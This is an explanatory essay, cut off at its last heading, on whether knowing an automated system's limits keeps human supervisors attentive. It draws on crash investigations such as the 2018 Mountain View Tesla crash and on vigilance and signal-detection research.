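# Whether knowing a system's limits prevents lapses of attention during supervision

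## What does supervising an automated system involve, and what could knowledge change?

Supervising an automated system means watching it do a task while remaining responsible for noticing its failures and stepping in. Airline pilots supervise autopilots, plant operators supervise control systems, and a growing number of drivers supervise cars that can steer and brake by themselves. Supervisors sometimes miss failures that they had time to catch. A common remedy is to teach them the system's limits, meaning the conditions in which it is unreliable, whether or not it gives a warning. This can teach people things they didn't know, but it is harder to establish whether it also keeps their attention from lapsing. Much of the evidence comes from driving, where millions of people supervise automation with little or no instruction.

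### The driver's job

Driving automation is usually rated on a scale from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full), set by the engineering society SAE International (2021). At Level 2, or partial driving automation, the system steers and controls speed at the same time. The driver must watch the road at all times and, in the words of the society's chart, "constantly supervise these support features".

The driver's job is different at Level 3. *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, Tellis's summary of joint work by six carmakers, compares the two levels using a traffic-jam system on a straight road where debris has just fallen from a truck. At Level 3, the system must detect that it is reaching its limits and issue a takeover request, a warning that the driver must resume control, early enough for a driver who was not watching to respond. At Level 2, the system is not required to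 detect the debris. It may stay on and drive into it without warning, which is called a silent failure. A Level 2 driver who waits for an alarm has therefore misunderstood the job, which includes spotting such problems.

Most of the time, the person supervising an automated system has no problem to find. *Underload on the Road* (2021), a review by psychologists at Tufts University, cites an analysis of one relatively advanced vehicle that needed something from its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or roughly every two and a quarter to almost four hours at 65 miles an hour. The interval will differ with the car and the road, but every improvement in the automation lengthens it.

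When a failure comes, the driver has seconds to respond. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a report by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examines crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. In 109 frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view. That time was under two seconds in 8 crashes, two to five seconds in 42, five to ten in 40, and ten or more in 19. In a set of 135 incidents with usable vehicle data, 82 percent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Because the data cover only crashes, they leave out every occasion on which a driver noticed in time and can't show how often drivers miss hazards. They do show that many of the drivers who crashed had enough time to act but did not use it.

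### Bainbridge's ironies

This worry long predates automated cars. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Designers who think human operators are unreliable try to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Operators then have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes them worse at both.

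Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use and a feel for what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get this feel. An operator who has to step in suddenly hasn't had time to do that.

Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Automatic alarms would have to take over this monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when an alarm fails. Operators also check less well after a system has performed acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

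According to *Underload on the Road*, performance in vigilance tasks falls mainly over the first 15 minutes and then levels off. A tired watcher still catches some signals, so calling sustained attention "impossible" is probably too strong. But performance that levels off at a poor standard is still a problem for someone supervising a car for hours.

Both sides of the later argument about training can cite Bainbridge. She suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training. She meant practice, often on simulators, in controlling the process and diagnosing faults, and she doubted that people would understand or remember much from classroom theory without it. For rare events that someone must notice quickly, she called for artificial assistance, "if necessary even alarms on alarms".

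### Four ways to miss a failure

A driver who hits a stationary truck with the automation on may not have known that the car could fail to brake for it. The driver's mental model, meaning their working understanding of what the system can do, cannot do and will do next, was then wrong. Car automation has many limits that a driver may not know about. In *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, Casner and Hutchins (2019) went through owners' manuals and found, for instance, that a collision-warning system may not detect pedestrians below a certain height. Adaptive cruise control, which follows the car in front, needs time to reassess when that car swerves, and will probably not cope if the car swerved to avoid a stopped vehicle. Mud on a single radar sensor can disable the function.

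Instruction can directly help drivers recognise a failure by teaching them that it exists and what it looks like. It can't cover every failure, though, since Casner and Hutchins also want drivers told that even the engineers don't know some of the situations in which automation fails.

Another driver knows all this and picks up a phone. Knowledge could change that choice by changing the driver's estimate of the risk. In a survey that Casner and Hutchins cite, 11 percent of drivers would consider napping, reading a newspaper or watching a film with a highway system engaged. Some of them presumably would not if they understood what the system leaves them to do. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman blames some carmakers for blurring the line between supervised and driverless cars, and holds that drivers who misjudge what they have bought fail to appreciate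 the need for continuous attention. But knowledge may not change the choice if the driver already estimates the risk about correctly, and this is possible because almost every trip passes without incident.

A third driver intends to keep watching but stops without deciding to. Psychologists call it mind-wandering when attention turns from the task to unrelated thoughts, often without the person noticing. A vigilance decrement is the measured decline in detecting rare signals, or in the speed of detecting them, as time on watch passes. Its cause is disputed. There is no obvious way for knowledge of the system's limits to prevent such a lapse directly, because a fact about radar sensors can inform a decision, but this driver doesn't make one. Knowledge might still help indirectly. A driver who knows where the system is weak might switch it off before a difficult junction, or might find watching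 less monotonous with particular things to look out for. Both are plausible, but they depend on the driver remembering the fact at the right time.

The last case is the hardest for an observer to detect, because the driver's eyes are on the road and the truck is in view. But the driver expects the car to deal with it, and by the time it is clear that the car will not, it is too late to respond. This resembles automation bias, which is following an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, including when the recommendation is wrong. A car rarely recommends anything, but a driver can take its steady speed as advice that all is well. Knowing the system's limits might make the driver readier to act, provided that what the driver learned applies to the scene ahead and outweighs hundreds of times when the car did brake.

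Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants, whether by decision or by habit. It can also fall somewhere between a choice and a lapse. Gouraud (2017) describes operators of highly reliable systems who feel that the system does not need their effort and "instinctively" put less of it into monitoring.

Crash records seldom separate the four. Vehicle logs of the kind NHTSA used show when a driver braked or steered, but a driver who was texting, one who was daydreaming, and one who was watching the truck and waiting for the car to slow down would all be likely to brake late.

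### Lack of knowledge or lack of attention

There are two rival explanations for why supervision fails. One is that supervisors mainly lack knowledge, and behave sensibly given their wrong beliefs about the system. The other is that they mainly cannot sustain attention, whatever they believe.

Casner and Hutchins make the fullest case that knowledge helps, using evidence from aviation. In the 1980s, cockpit automation led to new kinds of crashes when pilots misread what their autopilots were about to do. By 1996, about half the US airline fleet had advanced autopilots, but the crash rate had not fallen. It fell in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when airlines were adding human-factors research to their training, and Casner and Hutchins say that little else changed at the time. They want drivers to be taught in a similar way about the automation, their own limitations and how the task of driving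 has changed.

The argument from one industry's history is reasonable, but it is weaker as evidence about the effect of knowing a system's limits. The airlines' programme also taught teamwork and gave the pilot who was not flying an explicit monitoring role. Pilots are also selected for the job, and they have a colleague in the next seat. Any of these factors could explain the airlines' results.

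There is little doubt that drivers lack knowledge of these systems. The AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) reports that most drivers neither seek nor get formal instruction and learn mainly by trial and error, and that earlier research found instruction improves understanding. The project tested which materials drivers would choose to use, but did not establish whether the training works. Even if drivers can explain a system better after training, that does not show they will supervise it properly an hour into a drive.

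*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, states the attention diagnosis most bluntly. It reports complacency in both novices and experts and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concludes that automation bias affects both groups and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. If expertise does not protect people, a leaflet on system limits is unlikely to. However, the review ties complacency to situations where other manual tasks compete for the operator's attention. A driver with nothing else to do is in a different position, closer to that of Mackworth's bored watchkeepers.

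The camps are closer than this suggests. Casner and Hutchins include in their syllabus the fact that vigilance drops within about 15 to 20 minutes, and they admit that reminding drivers of the limits of their attention "does not enjoy a history of success". Casner told Axios, in *Drivers don't understand their cars' automated technology* (2019), that people are terrible at paying attention and think they are awesome at it. In its *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA blamed both Tesla's weak means of keeping drivers engaged and the gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

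The diagnoses do, however, imply different outcomes for drivers who already know that their car may not brake for a stationary truck. If ignorance is the main trouble, these drivers should catch that failure nearly every time, and most of the crashes should involve people who had never heard of it. If attention is the main trouble, informed drivers should do better when they happen to be looking, but they should look away or let their minds wander about as often as anyone else. They should also sometimes crash in circumstances they could have described beforehand, as seems to have happened at Mountain View, California, in 2018. A single such crash refutes only the claim that knowledge is enough. Finding out whether knowledge helps, and how much, requires comparing informed and uninformed drivers.

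### Attention times recognition

Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why the answer matters. To catch a silent failure a driver must be attending when it occurs, and must then recognise it as something that calls for action. Leaving aside lucky escapes by people who were not attending,

chance of catching = chance of attending × chance of recognising when attending.

The recognition term is lower when supervisors don't know about a failure or don't expect to have to act. Phones and daydreams lower the attention term. Suppose that a very good course on the system's limits raises recognition from 0.6 to 0.95.

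| | Untrained (recognition 0.6) | Trained (recognition 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Attention 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

For drivers who are attending 80 percent of the time when failures come, the course raises the number of failures they catch from 48 in a hundred to 76. Drivers who are attending 40 percent of the time catch only 38 after the same course, fewer than the attentive drivers catch without training. Of the 62 failures this trained but inattentive group misses, 60 are missed through inattention and 2 through poor recognition, so a better course could recover at most 2. Attentive, untrained drivers miss 52, including 32 because they don't recognize the failure, so teaching is the obvious thing to try with them.

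The attention figure has to describe the driver at the moment the system fails. If failures tend to happen after a long quiet stretch, an average over the whole drive will overstate how attentive the driver is at that moment.

The table also assumes that training does not change attention, but it could raise or lower it. If learning the limits makes drivers warier and raises attention in the inattentive group from 0.4 to 0.6, their catches would rise to 57 in a hundred, and the training would help far more than the table shows. Drivers who feel they now know where the car is weak might instead relax everywhere else. If attention in the better group fell from 0.8 to about 0.5, the whole benefit of the training would be gone. Experiments that track gaze and mind-wandering in trained and untrained drivers test this assumption.

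## Have people who knew a system's faults crashed while supervising it?

At least one person has, and the evidence is unusually good. Walter Huang, a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple, had told a friend that his Tesla kept steering towards the barrier at one exit on his way to work. On 23 March 2018, in Mountain View, California, the car steered towards the barrier again. He did not correct it and died after the crash. The fullest account is *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

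Other people have stopped watching systems that they knew could fail, but it is harder to establish what they knew. A driver said to have known about a fault may have only clicked past a warning, or may have already felt the car make the same mistake.

### What Huang knew

In Mountain View, a left-hand exit for State Route 85 splits from southbound US 101. A gore, a long triangle of pavement not meant for driving, separates the exit lane from the lane Huang used and ends at a concrete barrier. A crash attenuator, a cushion that collapses to slow a car down, stands in front of the barrier. Huang drove past it several times a week.

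He got his Model X in November 2017. His wife told investigators that he became very familiar with Autopilot and watched YouTube videos about it. She also remembered someone telling him to keep his hands on the wheel. The owner's manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limitations. Before drivers could use the steering function, they saw an on-screen warning to avoid highways with absent, faded or ambiguous lane markings. The line on the right side of the gore was worn and faded. But such warnings are poor evidence of what a driver has learned.

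A text message Huang sent to a friend on 19 March, four days before the crash, is better evidence. He wrote in Mandarin that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning" at the Route 85 split.

The car's data support this. Investigators found two mornings, 27 February and 19 March, when Autopilot steered left at what appeared to be the gore and Huang, with his hands on the wheel, steered back within two seconds. On 27 February, according to GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?*, Autopilot turned the steering wheel about 6 degrees, almost exactly as far as on the day of the crash. The records had no GPS positions, so the NTSB inferred the location from his route and routine. It checked only 15 days of morning commutes and may have missed other incidents.

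It is less clear whether Huang ever told Tesla about the problem. Palo Alto Online reported that his wife's account of his complaints reached investigators partly through a lawyer for the family, which was suing Tesla. He had taken the car in for service that month with a navigation fault that stopped the cruise control working, but the service adviser could not recall whether he had mentioned the gore. This casts little doubt on what Huang himself knew, because the text message and the steering data don't depend on anyone's memory.

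### The last ten seconds

On the morning of the crash, Huang set off for work at 8:59. Autopilot was on for the final 19 minutes of the drive. Early in that stretch it twice displayed a message to hold the wheel, once followed by a chime. In the last 15 minutes it gave no warning, although his hands came off the wheel several times for more than ten seconds.

The NTSB reconstructed the end of the trip from the car's data.

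| Seconds before impact | What the car did |
|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | Followed another car at about 65 mph |
| 5.9 | Began steering left towards the gore, about 560 feet from the attenuator |
| 3.9 | Was fully inside the gore, 375 feet away; no longer detected a car ahead and began speeding up from 62 mph towards the 75 mph Huang had set |
| 0 | Hit the attenuator at 71 mph |

This was a silent failure, which a Level 2 driver is supposed to catch. Autopilot gave no alert as it left the lane. The separate collision-warning system gave no warning either, because it wasn't designed to detect an attenuator. The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds, and Huang neither braked nor steered. The weather was clear and his view was unobstructed. When investigators drove the route a few days later at the same time of day, they found only minor glare and could see the lines of the gore.

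He had enough time. A correction as quick as the two earlier ones would have come with nearly four seconds to spare.

A strategy game was open on Huang's phone when he crashed. Logs from the phone show the same game running, with Autopilot on, during every morning commute that week. In the 11.5 minutes before the crash, the phone used about 204 kilobytes of data a minute, roughly what online gaming uses. Huang's wife said that he loved games on his phone but never played while driving. The logs don't show whether he was holding the phone when he crashed, which is why the NTSB called the game the "likely" distraction. Shepardson's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* reports, however, that investigators noted that most players of this game use both hands.

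### Should knowing have made him watch?

The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, thought knowing about the fault should have made the driver more attentive. According to ABC7 News' *Driver in 2018 fatal Mountain View Tesla crash was playing video game* (2020), he told the board's final hearing that a driver who knew the car had problems there might play a game for the rest of the ride and still think, "maybe I should be at least more vigilant at this particular location".

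The common-sense case for teaching people a system's limits is that nobody can watch everything all the time, but a person who knows where the trouble is can save their attention for it. Huang had nearly ideal knowledge for this purpose. He knew the exact place and which way the car would turn, and he had felt it happen that week.

On other days, he may even have done what Sumwalt described. According to the phone logs, the game was running during his commute on 19 March. That same morning, he had his hands on the wheel and caught the car steering towards the gore. He may have played on the easier stretches and returned to the wheel for the difficult one. If so, knowing about the fault did help him until the morning of the crash.

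There are at least two ways to explain what happened that morning. He might have stopped bothering to look up, perhaps because the fault had always been easy to correct. Or he might have meant to look up but been too absorbed in a game to notice that he had reached the place where the fault occurred, in which case knowing about the place would not have helped him. The records don't show which explanation is right. In both, though, the trouble began when he chose to look away from the road, so of the four ways to miss a failure, his crash fits the one in which a driver knows the limits and picks up a phone. Nothing suggests that he misunderstood what the car might do, and the NTSB expressly ruled out unfamiliarity with the vehicle or the road as a factor.

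Another board member, Michael Graham, a former test pilot, complained at the hearing that Tesla was in effect using customers as test drivers without training them. Training might have added something to Huang's knowledge, such as a fixed habit of switching Autopilot off before the exit.

### Causes other than the driver

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Autopilot steering into the gore because of the system's limitations, together with Huang's failure to respond, which it attributed to distraction and overreliance on Autopilot. It named Tesla's weak monitoring of drivers as a contributing cause. Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by sensing small forces on the steering wheel. In the conditions of Huang's commute, it displayed a message only after three minutes without any such force, so a driver could play a game for most of a trip and receive very few warnings.

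The NTSB concluded that Huang would most likely have survived if the crash attenuator he hit had been working. A Toyota Prius had crushed it eleven days earlier at more than 75 mph, and the driver of that car survived. The California Highway Patrol did not report the damage to the state transport department, whose workers found it eight days after the Prius crash and put out cones and a barricade. They replaced the attenuator three days after Huang's death. Vehicles had struck it at least five times in the three years before his crash, once fatally, so the place was dangerous even without Autopilot.

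The board also criticised NHTSA for its hands-off approach to partial automation, and pointed out that Apple had no policy against using its phones while driving. The Huang family's lawyer told ABC7 News that Huang had used Autopilot in a foreseeable way, given Tesla's claims about it. That is compatible with Sumwalt's remark, because a driver can know that he ought to be watching and the company that sold him the car can still have good reason to expect that he won't.

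### Trained people in test cars

Companies that develop self-driving cars have also employed people to supervise the cars, and these people knew from the start that the system was unfinished. In 2012 Google let employees from outside its self-driving project commute on the motorway in its cars. They had promised to watch the road the whole time and knew that cameras in the car were filming them, but some stopped watching anyway. Google later described one who turned round at 65 mph to look for a laptop in the back seat. In 2017 John Krafcik, the head of Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, said that others had napped or put on make-up.

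In the same year, Bloomberg reported that Ford's engineers had been dozing off in the company's test cars. Alarms, vibrating seats and a second engineer in the car had not stopped them.

Both stories describe people looking away or falling asleep, but neither describes a crash. The companies told them while explaining why they wanted to skip partial automation and build cars that need no supervision, so both had a reason to tell them. Neither story includes how many people stopped watching, or for how long. Still, the lapses are hard to explain by ignorance of the systems' limits. The Google employee who reached for a laptop made a choice, like Huang. Engineers who nod off usually haven't chosen to, so the Ford story is closer to the case of a driver who means to keep watching and stops without noticing.

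On 18 March 2018, five days before Huang's crash, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental system was driving the car, and Uber had trained the woman in the driver's seat and was paying her to supervise it. According to the NTSB, she had been streaming a television programme on her phone for the entire trip. The NTSB named distraction as the main factor and listed the lack of adequate measures against operator complacency as a contributing cause.

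The driver in Tempe must have known that the system could fail, since that was the reason for her job. But Huang's knowledge was much more specific. She may not have known how the car would handle someone crossing away from a crosswalk, which was the situation that mattered. Knowing this probably wouldn't have made any difference, because she was watching television and, like Huang, had chosen to look away. The Tempe crash is therefore good evidence that formal training and a duty to watch don't guarantee watching, but weaker evidence about the effect of knowing a particular limit.

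### The two BlueCruise crashes

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes eight days apart in 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E ran into a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph while using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. Neither driver braked or steered. BlueCruise monitors the driver with a camera, so investigators had a record of where both drivers were looking.

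In San Antonio, Texas, on the night of 24 February, the Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a lit and nearly empty motorway. The Honda's driver, who was very drunk, died. The road was straight enough that the Ford's driver could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds, and a woman driving ahead of him had seen it and changed lanes. He was using the car's central screen to follow directions to a charging station. The car had warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. In the last five seconds he repeatedly looked at the screen for a second or more at a time, and glanced at the road three times for a total of no more than 0.4 seconds. The car gave no further warnings, because even a glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer, and the system still classed him as attentive.

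The NTSB concluded that the driver understood what BlueCruise could and could not do, and that he looked away because he relied on it too much. The evidence that he understood the system is indirect. He declined through his lawyer to be interviewed, so the board relied on the facts that he had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and shown knowledge of the system when he spoke to Ford after the crash. These facts make it likely that he knew how to use BlueCruise and that he was supposed to watch the road.

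It does not show that he knew the relevant limit. Above 65 mph, the car's cruise control would not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford designed it this way to avoid sudden braking for bridges and road signs, but the owner's manual did not mention it. Automatic emergency braking was a separate function. According to the manual, it worked on stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, although darkness and other conditions could make it less reliable. Ford told investigators that it would not have expected the system to react in circumstances like these. A driver who had read the whole manual could therefore still have believed that the car would probably brake for a stopped vehicle.

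San Antonio is therefore a mixed case. The driver looked away after two warnings, so the most direct description is that he chose to be distracted. He may also not have known a fact about stationary vehicles that would have made him look up more often. He doesn't seem to have thought he was distracted, since he told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". People who check a map in short glances may well feel that they are still watching, and telling them about stationary vehicles would not correct that impression.

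In the early hours of 3 March in Philadelphia, the Ford was doing 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit when it hit a stopped car and pushed it into another. Both of the other drivers died. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver impaired, and tests also found cannabis. Investigators never interviewed her and could not establish how well she knew BlueCruise. The car was registered to someone with the same surname. Alcohol could account for her failure to react whatever she knew about the system's limits, so the crash shouldn't count for either side of the argument about knowledge.

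The case does show how misleading a record of gaze can be. The car recorded her gaze as directed at the windscreen for the last five seconds, but the single picture its camera saved shows her holding up what appears to be a phone between the steering wheel and the road. Without that picture, she would seem to have watched the hazard approach and waited for the car to deal with it.

In announcing its findings, the NTSB (2026) said that the drivers' overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes. The NTSB defines overreliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations it wasn't designed for. This definition covers both a driver who wrongly thinks the car will stop for anything and one who knows it won't and takes the chance, so a finding of overreliance doesn't show whether a driver knew the system's limits.

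### A driver who expected the car to brake

A false belief seems to have played a larger part in a crash at Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went straight through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her companion, Dillon Angulo.

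At trial in *Benavides v. Tesla*, McGee testified that he had expected the car to warn him or brake if something was in front of it. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. It argued that McGee had caused the crash by taking his eyes off the road while pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

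If McGee's account is right, better knowledge of the system might have helped. A driver who knows that the car might not stop, and that pressing the accelerator makes this more likely, has more reason to leave a dropped phone on the floor until he has parked. But McGee gave this account more than six years after the crash, and he had good reason to want an explanation for what he did. People also reach for dropped phones in cars with no automation. The jury was deciding who should pay, so its verdict does not establish how much his belief about the car affected his behaviour.

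McGee and Huang were each occupied with a phone when he needed to intervene. McGee apparently believed that the car would protect him, while Huang had written to a friend that it might not. This suggests that a false belief is one reason drivers look away, and that there are other reasons, which correcting the belief would not remove. Why informed people look away is a separate question with its own evidence.

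### The drivers nobody counts

Crash files leave out informed drivers who looked up in time, so Mountain View and Tempe don't show that knowing a system's faults does no good. Huang looked up in time on 27 February and 19 March, and those two mornings are on record only because he crashed later and someone went back through the data.

Suppose investigators examine 100 crashes involving the same fault and find that 40 of the drivers knew about it. Whether knowing helped depends on how much of the driving informed people did.

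| Share of all driving with the system done by informed drivers | Crash rate of informed drivers compared with uninformed |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 2.7 times as high |
| 40 percent | The same |
| 80 percent | One-sixth |

The same 40 crashes could mean that knowledge is dangerous, useless or very effective. In the last row, informed drivers do four times as much driving as the others but have only two-thirds as many crashes. Nobody has the figures for the left-hand column, so we can't tell how often knowledge works from a list of informed people who crashed.

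Even the count of crashes is incomplete. US carmakers have to report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems, but only once they learn of them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB asked about it. The NTSB considers the federal data on such crashes unlikely to be comprehensive. It had earlier recommended that manufacturers also report how many miles people drive using these systems, and by 2020 it classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable. Mileage data would help compare one system with another, but it would not show what each driver knew about the system's faults.

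Investigators usually learn what a driver knew by luck. Huang happened to text a friend. If he had kept his worries to himself, investigators would have found at most two small steering corrections, and might not have looked for them. Other drivers who knew about a fault and crashed anyway may appear in the files with no record of what they knew. This would make informed drivers look rarer among crashes than they are, whereas the attention that stories like Huang's attract makes them seem more common.

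A complete count would not settle the matter either, because drivers who know a lot about a system also differ from other drivers in other ways. Huang belonged to an online club for Model X owners and used Autopilot for most of his commute. Enthusiasts like him probably learn more about the faults and also spend more time exposed to them. That extra exposure could explain a higher crash rate per driver, while more practice or interest could explain a lower rate per mile. For a fair comparison, researchers need to choose at random which drivers learn the limits.

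The cases are also a poor guide to how attention fails when someone is trying to watch. Huang had the game running on each of five mornings, and the Tempe operator had her programme on from the start of the trip. Neither pattern looks like a vigilance decrement, because both people had largely given up watching in advance. Boredom may have had a lot to do with that, but investigators can check phone logs and have no similar record of boredom. If a driver had kept both hands on the wheel but thought about work for the last ten minutes, investigators would have found almost no evidence of it. Crash files therefore probably understate such lapses, and most of what researchers know about them comes from experiments in which people had nothing to do except watch.

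## Why does attention decline during long monitoring?

During the Second World War, British aircrew patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that indicated German submarines. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed. They had extensive training and every reason to do well, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book from the US National Academies. In 1943 the air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why they were missing blips. The experiments he published in 1948 began the laboratory study of this decline, known as the vigilance decrement. They are relevant to the argument about training because all the participants knew exactly what to look for.

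### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar with a simpler device, a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface like a clock hand, in equal steps, one per second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the watcher had to report it. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that this happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every hundred movements.

Detection of skips fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour watch. A half-hour break after the first half-hour fully restored performance.

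The usual size of the decline is uncertain. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 later studies. When the signal was stationary, such as a light growing brighter, the decline was small and stopped after about 35 minutes. It was larger for moving signals like Mackworth's pointer, and Teichner attributed the difference to tired eyes. He also complained that few experimenters had properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began. The familiar curve is also an average. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, note that individuals seldom follow it closely and that some studies find no decline. A driver therefore can't count on staying attentive for a fixed number of minutes.

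Mackworth tried several ways of helping his watchers. Some also had to wait for instructions by telephone. Waiting made them perform worse overall, but they improved sharply after an hour, when the only message came and encouraged them to try harder. The message both encouraged and interrupted them, so it is hard to tell which helped. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, favour the interruption. In their account, a phone call, a break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

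Other watchers had a second display, which showed an aircraft entering a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to be on high alert and expect more signals while it was there. This warning, which resembles telling a driver that a car is unreliable at junctions, made no difference. Shalev concludes that making people more aware of a task's aims does not relieve the decrement. But he also calls the danger zone "alleged", and if no extra signals came, the watchers had little reason to keep believing the warning.

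Accurate information about when and where to look seems to help. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reviews experiments in which people were faster and more accurate when signals came at regular intervals, and concentrated on the parts of a display where signals were more likely. Knowing that a car swerves at one particular exit gives a driver this kind of information, but knowing only that it may not brake for a stopped lorry does not, because the lorry could be anywhere.

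### What a falling detection rate can hide

A watcher who reports fewer skips may have become worse at telling them from ordinary movements, or may see them as well as before but have become less willing to report a doubtful one. *Beyond detection rate* criticizes research that relies on the detection rate alone, because that rate can be the same in both cases.

Signal detection theory, which the psychologist Donald Broadbent was applying to vigilance by 1961, separates the two. It assumes that every event leaves an impression on the watcher, and that signals tend to leave stronger impressions than ordinary events. Because the strengths overlap, the watcher has to choose a cut-off and respond only to impressions above it.

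The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of signals that the watcher reports. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of ordinary events that the watcher reports by mistake. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 0.5 gives 0, a rate of 0.85 gives 1.04 and a rate of 0.05 gives −1.64. The watcher's sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart signals and ordinary events lie in the watcher's impressions. The criterion, c, is the position of the watcher's cut-off for responding, relative to the midpoint between signals and ordinary events. A higher c means the watcher is more reluctant to respond.

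Suppose a watcher starts with a hit rate of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and an hour later the hit rate has fallen to 0.70. How to interpret this drop depends on whether the false-alarm rate has also changed.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 0.85 | 0.05 | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Later, with fewer false alarms | 0.70 | 0.02 | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| Later, with as many false alarms | 0.70 | 0.05 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
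| Later, not attending 18 percent of the time | 0.70 | 0.04 | 2.26 | 0.61 |

If the false-alarm rate has dropped to 0.02, sensitivity has barely changed and the criterion has more than doubled. The watcher can still tell a skip from an ordinary step but now needs stronger evidence before reporting one. If the false-alarm rate has stayed at 0.05, sensitivity has clearly fallen. The criterion rises in that case too, but only because signals and ordinary events have moved closer together, which shifts the midpoint between them while the cut-off stays where it was.

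The bottom row describes someone whose eyesight and caution are unchanged, but who spends 18 percent of the watch thinking about something else and not responding. Hits and false alarms both fall by 18 percent. The formulas then show lower sensitivity and greater caution, although neither has changed while the person is attending. Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett raised this possibility in 1963, pointing out that a watcher also decides, or fails to decide, whether to look at the display.

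### Which of these changes happens?

Researchers have disagreed for more than sixty years about whether watchers become less sensitive to signals or just more cautious about reporting them. In 1963 Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that watchers became more cautious and lost no sensitivity. In the same year Jane Mackworth and a colleague, using a clock hand that occasionally paused, reported that sensitivity fell. By 1979 Raja Parasuraman had concluded that both could be right. In his account, caution grew in many kinds of tasks, but sensitivity declined only when events came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a remembered standard, and even then not always. A larger analysis in 1995 challenged this conclusion by finding some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies.

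Part of that loss may be an artefact. Most watchers make hardly any false alarms, so their false-alarm rate can barely fall when they become more cautious. When a watcher makes none in either half of a session, the researcher has to substitute a small number, because d′ can't be calculated from a rate of zero. If the number is the same for both halves, a drop in the hit rate from 0.85 to 0.70 will always appear as a loss of 0.51 in d′, even if the watcher has only become more cautious.

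Thomson and colleagues, whose work Klein and Feltmate describe, tested this by asking participants to respond whenever a word in a list named a four-legged creature. For some participants, the researchers included occasional names of creatures without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets with responses to these lures, the researchers found that participants still grew more cautious over time but no longer lost sensitivity. Critics replied that the argument ignored much of the earlier research, and Klein and Feltmate agree that it does not rule out a loss of sensitivity in every task.

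Recent work has moved towards the possibility that Jerison and Pickett raised. Researchers can estimate lapses separately by varying the strength of the signal, because a person who isn't paying attention misses even an obvious one. An early study of this kind found evidence for growing caution, lapses and a loss of sensitivity. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies found that the first two were robust and the loss of sensitivity was not. This suggests that a supervisor who misses a failure late in a session has often either hesitated or not been paying attention. It doesn't settle what happens in a car, where a hazard is more complicated than a brighter light and nobody routinely records false alarms.

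### What knowledge could change

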